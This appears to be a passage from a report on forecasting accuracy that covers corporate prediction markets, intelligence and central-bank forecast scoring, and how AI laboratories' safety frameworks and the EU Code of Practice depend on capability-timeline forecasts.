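Outside readers have also found large errors in older compute-based forecasts, which estimate how much computing power transformative AI would need and when developers could afford it. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that such errors are normal and gives two examples. In one, Kokotajlo objected that a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI assumed running costs 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. In the other, correcting some key inputs to Tom Davidson's takeoff model moved its median date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

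Both examples come from forecasters defending their own mistakes, but Davidson's shows that a review can move a date earlier as well as later. His model also inspired many of the choices in the AI 2027 model, so an error in one influential forecast can spread to others. Sarma and colleagues recommend permanent funding for independent groups that would challenge such models' assumptions, test how much each one matters and compare the predictions with outcomes, much of which the critics of AI 2027 did in their spare time.

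### Whether the forecast became more accurate

titotal found a real bug, exposed a misleading graph and helped persuade the forecasters to abandon part of their method. Those are improvements in the model whatever happens next, but they don't show that its dates are closer to the truth. The corrections moved the time-horizon median 27 months later, and new evidence then moved the forecasters' own medians back by a year or more.

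One test is whether a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027. If one does, the original forecast of 55% will have a Brier penalty of 0.20 and the corrected forecast of 30% a penalty of 0.49. If none does, the penalties will be 0.30 and 0.09. Neither result would settle which model was better, since an event with a 30% chance often happens. The forecasts also assume that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI down, so the test won't count if they do. No one can score titotal against the forecasters, because titotal's own scenario, *Slopworld*, is explicitly not a forecast.

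Whether the corrections would have changed an organisation's plans depends on the probability at which it would act. The laboratory in the earlier example builds safeguards when the probability of a dangerous capability passes 10%, so it would have built them at either 55% or 30%. A company that would restructure its engineering department only above 40% would have gone ahead in April 2025 and stopped after the corrections.

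## Forecasting records in companies, intelligence agencies and central banks

Most of the forecasts in AI 2027 can't be checked yet, but car makers, intelligence agencies and central banks have had years to compare forecasts with events. The forecasters in these organisations were colleagues with careers to protect, unlike the strangers in the volunteer tournaments. Several of the organisations built systems that forecast well and then made little use of them.

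### Prediction markets at three companies

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) analysed internal markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate that the published version calls Firm X. Cowgill had helped create Google's market, and Zitzewitz had worked briefly at Google and Ford.

| | Google | Ford | Firm X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
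| Markets | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades per trader | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Main subjects | Quarterly goals, such as launch dates and user numbers | Weekly car sales and the appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |

The hardest test of the prediction markets was at Ford, because the company already employed experts to forecast weekly sales. Across 78 forecasts (six vehicle models over 13 weeks), the market's mean squared error was 26% lower than the experts'. With so few forecasts, a gap that large could arise by chance about 10% of the time.

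The evidence from the other two companies is statistically stronger, but it compares their markets with weaker forecasts. Google asked product managers to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz worked out a forecast from those ranges. The market's squared error was 27% lower than that forecast's. In similar comparisons at Firm X, it was 8% and 9% lower. The people who set the ranges knew the subject well but may have put less effort into them than Ford's experts put into an official forecast.

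Ford would probably have done best to keep both its experts and its prediction market. When Cowgill and Zitzewitz combined the two forecasts to best fit actual sales, the experts' official forecast received over a third of the weight. The experts evidently knew something that the traders didn't. At Google, however, the managers' ranges added nothing useful to the market price.

### Optimism about one's own employer

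In Google's internal prediction markets, employees were too optimistic about events they could influence. When they traded on whether a project would finish on time, the price of the good outcome was about 24 percentage points too high, after allowing for other biases. Prices showed no clear optimistic bias in markets on demand for Google's products, and a slight pessimistic bias in markets on outside news.

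Some traders may have wanted to make their own projects look good. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. New employees, most of whom had come straight from university, were also unusually optimistic. They may have treated deadlines as predictions, although Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet only about 65% of the time.

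Traders' mood also seems to have affected prices. After a 2% rise in Google's share price, the prices of good outcomes rose by 3 or 4 points, and the effect disappeared within a couple of days. An earlier paper on the same markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), also found that people who sat within a few feet of each other traded alike, so a thousand traders supplied far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

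These biases had largely disappeared by the end of the period. Traders with good records bet against the biases and made a profit, while unsuccessful traders tended to stop taking part. Prizes probably helped, since Google converted each trader's winnings into raffle tickets, which rewarded profits without encouraging extreme bets the way a single prize for first place can.

Ford's market on new features did not run long enough in its first form to show whether it would improve in the same way. Traders predicted whether each feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group, and hardly any of the features that traded at about 50% reached it. After about two weeks, Ford began to pay traders according to the final market price instead of the focus group's answer. Traders then had to predict each other, so, as with reciprocal scoring, they could agree on a wrong price and still be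 paid.

Ford later said that it had decided against a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in the features market. This was reasonable even though the market's forecasts were badly calibrated. The market overrated most features, so a low price was a good reason to drop a feature, though a middling one did not justify building it.

### Why accurate markets closed

A small market can evidently work if its members keep trading. Companies often have to limit the number of traders because the questions are confidential, and a market with few traders can stall or follow one person's bias. Firm X's market had only 57 traders, but its prices showed almost no bias. The firm had invited 58 people with relevant knowledge, and an automated market maker always offered them a price. The questions also concerned events outside the firm, so nobody was betting on whether a colleague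 would meet a deadline.

Managers can be a bigger obstacle. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it forecast trouble for a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. The managers may have already known about the problems and not wanted the whole staff to find out. They may also have wanted to be able to blame a failure on bad luck, which is harder when a market has predicted it months before. Publicly traded companies also have a legal worry, because an accurate internal forecast can count as inside information. Google ran no markets on its advertising revenue for this reason.

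At least once, a pessimistic market forecast helped Google meet a goal. The company had failed for six quarters to hire an executive for a new project, and traders in its prediction market gave the effort little chance of succeeding. A senior manager told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then explained that the company had changed the kind of candidate it was looking for. Google made the hire that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test such effects by randomly choosing which goals got a market, but Google had too few goals for them to detect any plausible effect.

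Google's first prediction market, Prophit, closed because its creators could not launch it to the public, not because of its forecasts. According to Schwarz, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, they treated it as a trial for a public product and spent years seeking permission from American regulators, but political opinion turned against new financial products after the 2008 crisis. Without a public launch to work towards, they could not get engineers, most of the team left, and the last markets paid out in 2011.

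### Google's second attempt

Schwarz, then an engineer at Google, started a second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. Employees used it to predict when offices would reopen and when vaccines would arrive. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Google's announcement that more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees had placed a bet, ten times as many as in the first market. Schwarz found the same optimism about Google that Cowgill had found.

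Few managers wanted to pay for the forecasts. Schwarz offered them to the teams that predict how many computers and how much power Google's data centres will need, where an error can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that the market would be more accurate. But hundreds of people used the existing forecasts, and the managers' incentives were to make them easier to explain, adjust and connect to other systems. The forecasting process also helped decide which parts of Google got scarce equipment, and a market price would have disrupted that.

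He had met a different objection at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, where he built a prototype market on safety measures. A vice-president agreed that it would help divisions share information, but said his own division was trying to restrict that information.

Schwarz also blames himself for asking the wrong questions. In 2022 he ran a contest on large language models, with questions such as when Google would add them to Gmail. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he concluded that executives would have cared more about what Microsoft and OpenAI were going to do. The answers to questions about competitors also don't embarrass any of the company's own managers. However, employees have less private information about competitors, so the market's advantage over an outside forecaster would probably be smaller.

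As of August 2024, a team in Google's behavioural economics group was still running the market. Schwarz cites a test from *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), a report for the lending company Upstart. The test is that a market should cost less than its information is worth. By that test, even a very accurate forecast is worth nothing if no manager would act differently after reading it.

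### Scoring Canadian intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts routinely make forecasts, but agencies seldom check them systematically. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman say in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in American intelligence resist measuring accuracy and prefer to have reviewers criticise the analysis. Reviewers can judge whether an argument is sound but not whether an agency's "likely" means 60% or 90%.

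A Canadian government unit made such a check possible by attaching numbers to its forecasts. Its Middle East and Africa analysts used nine probabilities, ranging from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. The numbers appeared only in internal drafts, not in the reports sent to senior officials.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts had made between 2005 and 2011. Experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. The mean Brier score was 0.074, and it divides into the three parts described in the first section:

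0.240 (uncertainty) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

The analysts' forecasts removed about three quarters of the uncertainty, and 94% of them were on the right side of 50%. Senior analysts were better than junior analysts at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, which was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts become cautious because they have to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials. They found that raising the odds to the power 2.2 gave the best calibration. On the unit's own scale, 75% became 90%, and 90% became 100%. The average deviation from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

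An agency should not adopt that adjustment as it stands. Mandel and Barnes chose the power to fit the same forecasts that they tested it on, and they warn other agencies against copying it. Changing 90% to 100% also turns a strong warning into a claim of certainty, which incurs an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if it proves wrong. The formula gives about 99%, which becomes 100% only when rounded to the unit's scale.

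The choice of questions may also partly explain the good scores. Analysts decided what to forecast as they wrote their reports, and a report can include safe forecasts, such as that an alliance of convenience will not become a lasting one. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with those from tournaments, where organisers tried to avoid near-certain events. Another fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for the experts to resolve clearly. Assigning those cases partial outcomes raised the Brier score only to 0.090, so leaving them out does not explain the good result.

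In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) translated words such as "likely" into numbers. As before, the 2,013 forecasts they could code showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

### The American intelligence market

American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network in 2010. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts on it, trading points instead of money. IARPA ran forecasting tournaments for outside volunteers over the same years, so the agencies could compare the market's forecasts with the volunteers' forecasts.

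Goldstein and colleagues compared the outsiders with the market on 139 questions and found the outsiders more accurate. The Good Judgment Project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, against 0.23 for the market. That method pooled forecasts from a much wider group of volunteers than the superforecasters, and its rival was a market, not the analysts' reports. The study therefore does not show, as people often say, that superforecasters beat analysts with access to classified information by 30%. Adjusted polls had also beaten a market in the project's own trial, so some of the gap may come from how each system combined its forecasts, and the result does not show that classified information was useless.

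Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 highly regarded reports. They drew 99 questions from the reports and posted them on the market. The reports gave no numerical probabilities, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. The market's forecasts were off by an average of 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42.

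In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) doubts that the analysts' estimates fairly represent the reports, because the estimates correlated strongly with forecasts the analysts had made before reading them. Those earlier forecasts, made by five analysts working alone, were about as accurate as the market, which had hundreds of regular users. The analysts' mean Brier score was 0.194 and the market's was 0.188. After the analysts read the reports, their score improved to 0.150, though chance could explain that lead over the market.

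The study provides better evidence that the reports were unclear. Analysts' readings of the same report differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, so officials who read such a report carefully could still prepare for different events.

The reports could still help readers forecast. In 37 cases, an analyst read a report and moved her own forecast away from what she thought the report implied. In 32 of them, the move made her forecast more accurate, presumably because the report's account of causes was better than its conclusion. Stastny and Lehner suggest using a crowd to forecast what will happen and written reports to explain why.

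Neither the market nor the reports were well calibrated. When the market probability was between 60% and 80%, the event happened in 4 of 15 cases. The way the questions were written may partly explain this. In an example that Stastny and Lehner invented to resemble the real reports, a warning of "widespread fighting" became a question about whether there would be at least 100 deaths within a week. The question could resolve "no" even if the analyst was right about the fighting.

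### Why analysts ignored it

One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total. IARPA, which develops new methods but does not run them permanently, handed the market to the National Intelligence Council and later got it back. No other agency took it on, and its funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals what such systems need to survive. Fifteen pointed to bureaucratic obstacles, 14 to a lack of interest among decision-makers and 12 to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two said the systems were hard to use, and two mentioned distrust of unfamiliar methods. Most of the 25 had some connection to forecasting projects, so analysts who never looked at the market might give other reasons.

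Some feared that numerical forecasts would leave a record of who had been wrong. Others objected that the market gave junior analysts' views the same standing as those of senior analysts. One interviewee argued that most important decisions do not depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. That is true of some decisions, but a government that would evacuate an embassy at 30% needs to know which figure is right.

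Interviewees most often suggested having a senior official ask for the forecasts. Sixty percent also favoured requiring analysts to mention a crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. This would get the forecasts read and reveal analysts' reasons for disagreeing, though several interviewees warned that analysts would treat the rule as a formality.

Britain has a similar platform, the Cosmic Bazaar, for questions about geopolitical flashpoints. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes its users as civil servants, diplomats, intelligence professionals and academics of varying seniority. They forecast anonymously and debate the questions, and their accuracy is assessed continually. Anonymity should make it easier for a junior official to contradict a senior one. But good scores alone would not protect the platform, since they did not protect the American market.

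### The Bernanke review of the Bank of England

Central banks cannot ignore their forecasts so easily, because they publish them and partly base interest rates on them. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the Bank of England's 2% target and its earlier forecasts. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods, and he published *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* in April 2024.

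Bernanke found that the Bank of England's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and outside forecasters. The pandemic and the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine had surprised nearly everyone. A large error alone isn't enough to tell whether a forecaster was careless or the event was hard to foresee, so it is important to compare forecasters who faced the same events.

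He did find serious weaknesses inside the Bank. Some of its software was out of date, and staff spent time on makeshift repairs that they could have spent on analysis. Its main economic model had significant shortcomings. Staff corrected the model's output by judgment, and small adjustments from one forecast to the next could hide that the model was failing.

The Bank's central forecast was also easy to misread, because it assumed that interest rates would follow the path that financial markets expected. Suppose markets expect rates of 5%, and the Bank forecasts that inflation would fall to 1.5% at that rate. If the Bank's committee cuts rates instead and inflation settles at 2%, simple scoring would show an error of half a point, even though the forecast may have been exactly right about what would have happened at 5%.

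Bernanke made 12 recommendations, giving priority to modernising the software. He also wanted the Bank to replace or thoroughly revise its model, have staff routinely analyse large forecast errors, and publish alternative scenarios, such as one in which wages keep rising quickly. He proposed dropping the fan charts, whose shaded bands show a range of probabilities around the central forecast, because he thought the public learned little from them.

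Scenarios can show what the Bank would do if its main assumptions failed, but nobody can score a scenario that has no probability attached. If the Bank stops publishing probabilities, it should at least keep recording them internally. Otherwise it will find it harder to learn whether its uncertainty ranges were too narrow or too wide, and it needs to know this especially after a run of large errors.

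The Bank agreed to act on all 12 recommendations. In late 2024 its committee began to organise its discussion around three possible explanations for persistent inflation, and in May 2025 it published scenarios with figures. From November 2025 its minutes included a statement by each member. These changes make disagreement easier to see, but it is too early to tell whether the forecasts have improved. The Bank forecasts up to three years ahead, and inflation has been less turbulent than in 2022, which would reduce errors under any method.

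### What quick feedback does for calibration

Weather forecasters are a standard example of very well-calibrated experts, and Mandel and Barnes cite them as such. They forecast the same kinds of event every day and learn the outcome by the next. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on 100 days in a year and it rains on 50 of them, she can be confident that her 30% is too low. Someone who answers one yes/no question a quarter would need 25 years to collect 100 results.

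The other organisations differ greatly in how much their forecasters could learn in this way:

| Forecasts | Who chose the questions | Who saw the forecasts | Wait for outcomes | Were scores kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first market | Organisers, with product managers setting ranges | All employees | Usually within a quarter | Yes, with public rankings |
| Google's second market | Mainly Schwarz, who also traded and resolved them | Employees | Varied | Yes, with public rankings |
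| Ford's sales market | The company | Selected staff | A few weeks | Yes |
| Firm X's market | Organisers in strategic planning | Invited staff | Usually a month | Yes, with the best traders named |
| Canadian reports | The analysts who wrote them | Analysts and managers saw the numbers | Up to about a year | Only when researchers scored them later |
| American intelligence market | Administrators, and researchers for the 99 test questions | Staff on the classified network | Often months to a year | Yes |
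| Bank of England | The Bank, which forecasts the same quantities each time | The public | Months to three years | Yes, but Bernanke wanted more analysis of errors |
| Weather services | The services, which forecast the same quantities each time | The public | Often a day | Yes |

The manager who started Firm X's market wanted his colleagues to stop saying that things simply would or wouldn't happen. Of the three companies, Firm X had the most trades per person and the best-calibrated prices, which fits the idea that feedback improves calibration. But its prices were well calibrated from the beginning, so the choice of traders and questions may have mattered more than practice.

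The Canadian analysts did not receive regular scores, yet they still distinguished very well between what would and wouldn't happen. However, they had no way to discover that events they rated 75% likely happened roughly 90% of the time. Feedback may therefore help experts learn how far to trust their own judgment more than it helps them understand their subject. An organisation whose forecasts take a long time to resolve can provide some feedback by adding questions on the same subject that resolve within a month, although good calibration a month ahead does not guarantee good calibration three years ahead.

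## How AI laboratories forecast, and how their position differs

An AI laboratory can learn within weeks whether it correctly forecast its next model's test scores, so its feedback can be as quick as Ford's. Unlike Ford, a laboratory builds the system it forecasts, usually decides for itself whether a forecast came true, and may have to delay a product if a dangerous capability appears. Earlier sections covered laboratories' predictions from smaller models and surveys of their staff. Laboratories have published much less about forecasts that rely on judgment, and most of those forecasts appear in safety documents.

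### Forecasters from outside the laboratory

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that the launch would push competitors to hurry and neglect safety, which it called acceleration risk. According to the model's system card, the company recruited expert forecasters to predict how changing the launch's timing, publicity or commercial terms would affect this risk. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or promoted GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI added that quiet publicity could have a limited effect when people could easily try the new abilities, and it described its methods as experimental.

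These forecasts compared options open to managers. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have often neglected forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of an event whether their actions would change it. However, only one option is ever carried out. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without the extra six months, so nobody can observe whether waiting would have helped. The system card also gave the direction of the forecasts but no probabilities, so readers can't score them.

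Google DeepMind commissioned forecasts that are easier to score. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini models for abilities such as deception, hacking and spreading to other computers. The company then hired professional forecasters to predict when models would reach set scores on the tests. Their median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. To score those forecasts, somebody has to run the same tests on later models and publish the results, but a laboratory has little reason to keep running a test once its models pass it easily.

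### Safety thresholds that contain a forecast

Many developers publish safety frameworks that state which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI said in the first draft of its framework, released in December 2023, that it would forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the framework versions companies were using in November 2025, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

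In those versions, all three companies define a threshold partly by how much AI speeds up AI research. Each therefore needs a baseline, and they chose different ones:

| Company | What counts as a large acceleration | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time, for several months | The pace in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster progress because developers use AI | Historical rates |
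| Anthropic | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI |

OpenAI's baseline is in the past, so nobody has to forecast it, although people can disagree about what counts as a generation. Anthropic's baseline is partly a forecast, because it includes the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. As AI does more of the research, the last period without its help becomes more distant, and the company has to extrapolate further to estimate what the rate would have been without it.

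Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if it observed or expected a doubling, so a forecast alone could be enough. It would also do so if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.

The policy illustrates a doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year compute grows threefold and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, for a ninefold increase overall. At double the rate, one year would bring the increase of two normal years, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If AI doubled only the rate at which methods improved, compute would still contribute a threefold increase and methods would contribute a ninefold one. The total would be 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress. If compute grew at its normal rate, methods would have to improve three times as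 fast to double the overall rate. If compute also grew faster, Anthropic would have to judge how much of the gain came from automation and how much from spending.

A decision could depend heavily on the baseline. In METR's earlier estimate, Anthropic's benchmark index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Treating that interval as a probability distribution gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. But Anthropic also requires a comparison with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models. If that progress was 20% faster than the average METR used, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

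Anthropic promises an outside review of any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and leaves important information out of its public version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so an error in its baseline could prevent the review that might have found the error. A trust that helps govern the company can also request a review at any time.

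Whether Anthropic would delay a model depends on a second forecast, about its competitors' progress. It promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company that wants to continue therefore has a reason to forecast that its rivals are close behind, and outsiders would find that forecast hard to check. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

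Google DeepMind's framework relies on a forecast in another way. The company sets alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous, so that it can respond before a model reaches those levels. The right gap between threshold and level depends on how much models will improve before the next test. As an example of a dangerous level, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, defines a cyber risk tier by a 50% success rate on challenges that take a typical expert eight hours.

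Suppose a company tests its models every three months and expects their time horizon to double every four months. The horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 between tests, so the company should set the alert at about 4.8 hours. If the doubling time shortened to two months, a model just below the alert at one test would have a horizon of more than 13 hours at the next.

The thresholds can change too. Anthropic surveyed staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, but that threshold does not appear in version 3.4 of its policy. The company issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anyone who forecasts when a company will cross one of its own thresholds should save the wording, because it may change before the question resolves.

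### Goals with dates

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) includes a rare public forecast from a laboratory about its own models. The company considers it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI. One reader could take "plausible" to mean 5% and another 50%, and no outcome in early 2027 would prove the statement wrong. If a safeguard were worth building only if that probability exceeded 10%, the two readers would decide differently about whether to build it.

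The roadmap's dated goals are easier to check. Anthropic aimed, by 1 January 2027, to find more weaknesses in its safeguards through its own attacks than through its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to look for them. In October 2026 it announced that it had succeeded. Its automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of safeguards against biological weapons. The result is more convincing because the company chose the test in advance, though it also judged the result itself.

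Other goals ended less clearly. Anthropic moved the first deadline for two experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026 because it preferred to put the staff on other security work. In October it judged both "broadly achieved", although it had done less on physical security than on building prototypes. It also retired a goal about keeping Claude to its published principles after finding that one of the planned checks caught nothing that existing reviews had missed.

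These results are weak evidence about forecasting skill. Anthropic describes its goals as ambitious but achievable, so it may not expect to meet all of them. It can also move staff to any goal that is falling behind. Google's quarterly goals had the same ambiguity. A company could remove this ambiguity by publishing how likely it thinks it is to meet each date.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more ambitious goals, which were to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. He acknowledged that the company might fail. In September 2026 OpenAI judged, by its own measurements, that it had achieved the first goal.

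By naming a date, the company risked missing it in public. But "intern" is too vague to settle whether it met that date. Suppose an intern has to complete research tasks that take a person 24 working hours. Under METR's formula, with a steepness of 0.6, a model that succeeds at half of such tasks would reach a 90% success rate only on tasks of about 37 minutes. If horizons doubled every 89 days, a company that required 90% would wait about 15 months longer than one that required 50%. A company that sets the required success rate after seeing the results therefore has some freedom to choose when it can claim success.

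### Timeline estimates under the European Code

The European Union has asked companies to make this kind of forecast more systematically. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories.

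The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute copy) applies only to the most capable models. It requires signatories to divide each major risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, into tiers and describe the safeguards each tier would need. Under Measure 1.1, a company must also estimate, for each risk, when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also take into account surveys and forecasts it has made with other companies.

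In an invented example, a company's best model has a time horizon of two hours on cyber challenges, and its next tier starts at eight hours, which is two doublings away. If the company expects each doubling to take three to seven months, it would estimate that its models will reach the tier in 6 to 14 months. It would also state that the estimate assumes its planned growth in compute, the same tools in the tests and no pause in training. These assumptions matter as much as the dates because the company can use them later to tell whether a miss came from a poor forecast or a change of plan.

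A company can forecast when its models will reach the next tier only if it has defined that tier. METR's template therefore includes at least one tier beyond the capabilities of the company's current models. It also has a heading for estimated timelines to higher tiers, so a company that follows the template can't easily forget that these estimates are required.

Measure 1.1 does not require companies to score their past estimates, and a cautious company could satisfy it with a range too wide to be of much use. But signatories must notify the EU's AI Office of their framework and explain each change to it in a log. The AI Office could compare successive versions to see whether a company's estimated dates keep moving in the same direction, which would suggest a bias.

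The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to study the frontier of AI and consider what it meant for the office. They recommended a technical foresight unit to do this.

In March 2026 the signatories discussed combining the companies' anonymised forecasts into an overall view of the industry, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The discussion took place at the third meeting of a taskforce that the AI Office chairs.

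It is unclear whether the exercise has begun. The taskforce met again on 17 July, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) mentions monitoring models after release, copyright, and when a company may cite its rivals' behaviour to justify taking more risk, but not forecasts. The German magazine article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (Digital Magazin, 2026), which summarises the AI Office's report on the meeting, does not mention forecasts either.

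Pooling could help because each company has seen results that the others have not. But averaging the answers to Measure 1.1 would not show when the first company will reach a tier. If three companies each estimate a 20% chance of exceeding a tier within a year, the average is 20%. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 49%. If all three depend on the same breakthrough, that probability is still 20%. The AI Office would need to ask a separate question about the industry, or estimate how closely the companies' progress is linked.

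Companies also define their own tiers, so two firms could give different dates because one set a higher threshold. They would have to forecast results on the same test before anyone could sensibly pool their answers.

Anonymity is hard to preserve in a group this small. Suppose five companies' average estimate is 14 months, and one company's new figure lowers it to 12. That company's estimate must have fallen by ten months. Competitors who know which company has just finished a training run could guess whose estimate changed. Publishing a rounded median only after several companies have updated would reveal less.

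Competition law may also make it harder for AI laboratories to share forecasts, since the dates when they expect new capabilities are commercially sensitive. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. He was responding to a proposal for coordination on safety standards, but a regulator could have similar doubts about rivals that exchange forecasts.

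Companies' public statements vary. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements separate from its voluntary policy. The voluntary policy's table of thresholds gives no dates, and Anthropic's forecast for early 2027 is in the roadmap. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) takes its risk categories from the Code's safety chapter. METR's template provides for companies to publish summaries of their frameworks where necessary, so a company could give the AI Office a detailed estimate without publishing it.

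The AI Office also has stronger tools than a taskforce. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the office used new powers on 24 August to send leading laboratories formal requests for information about security practices, but not about timelines.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A published forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began in the 1960s as an observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. The Semiconductor Industry Association later used it as a baseline for the industry's plans. In 1996 Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip maker knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace with the predicted growth.

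AI forecasts could work the same way. Investors who expect rapid progress supply the money for it, and a laboratory that expects a rival to automate research next year may hurry to do so first. A pooled forecast from the Code's signatories could have this effect even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

Suppose a capability has a 20% chance of arriving this year if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing a forecast adds half the published probability to that chance. If forecasters publish 20%, the chance becomes 30%. If they anticipate this and publish 30%, it becomes 35%. The only forecast that equals the resulting chance is 40%, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. Forecasters who publish 40% can therefore be perfectly calibrated even though publishing the forecast doubled the risk they were warning about from 20% to 40%.

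A warning can have the opposite effect. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening without a forecast, and publishing a forecast makes companies cautious enough to lower that chance by half the published probability. The forecast that matches its own effect is then 20%, because publishing it lowers the chance by 10 percentage points. In both cases, a good accuracy score can't show whether publishing the forecast was wise. To judge that, an organisation needs to estimate how likely the event would have been if it had published nothing.

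Laboratories face this problem more than most forecasters because they can decide the outcome directly. Fladgate reports that in September 2026 the heads of the four leading laboratories endorsed a slowdown, and that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. Someone who had forecast that OpenAI would release a stronger model that autumn could have been wrong even if they had predicted its technical progress correctly. A question about what a company's models can do internally would avoid this, but outsiders may be unable to resolve it.

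### Comparison with other organisations

The table compares AI laboratories with the organisations in the previous section.

| | AI laboratories | Other companies | Intelligence agencies | Central banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the event | High for their own models, low for rivals' | High for launch dates, low for prices | Usually low | Partial, through interest rates |
| Private data | Unreleased models, test results and training plans | Project progress and sales | Classified reports | Some, but the main statistics are public |
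| Speed of feedback | Weeks for tests, years for major milestones | Weeks to months | Months to a year | Months to three years |
| Who judges the outcome | Often the laboratory | Organisers, from sales figures or launch dates | Reviewers or outside researchers, if anyone | Anyone, from official statistics |
| Commercial and safety incentives | Fast progress attracts money, but dangerous capabilities bring costs and delay | Staff want their projects to look good | Analysts fear blame for errors | Banks want the public to trust their target |
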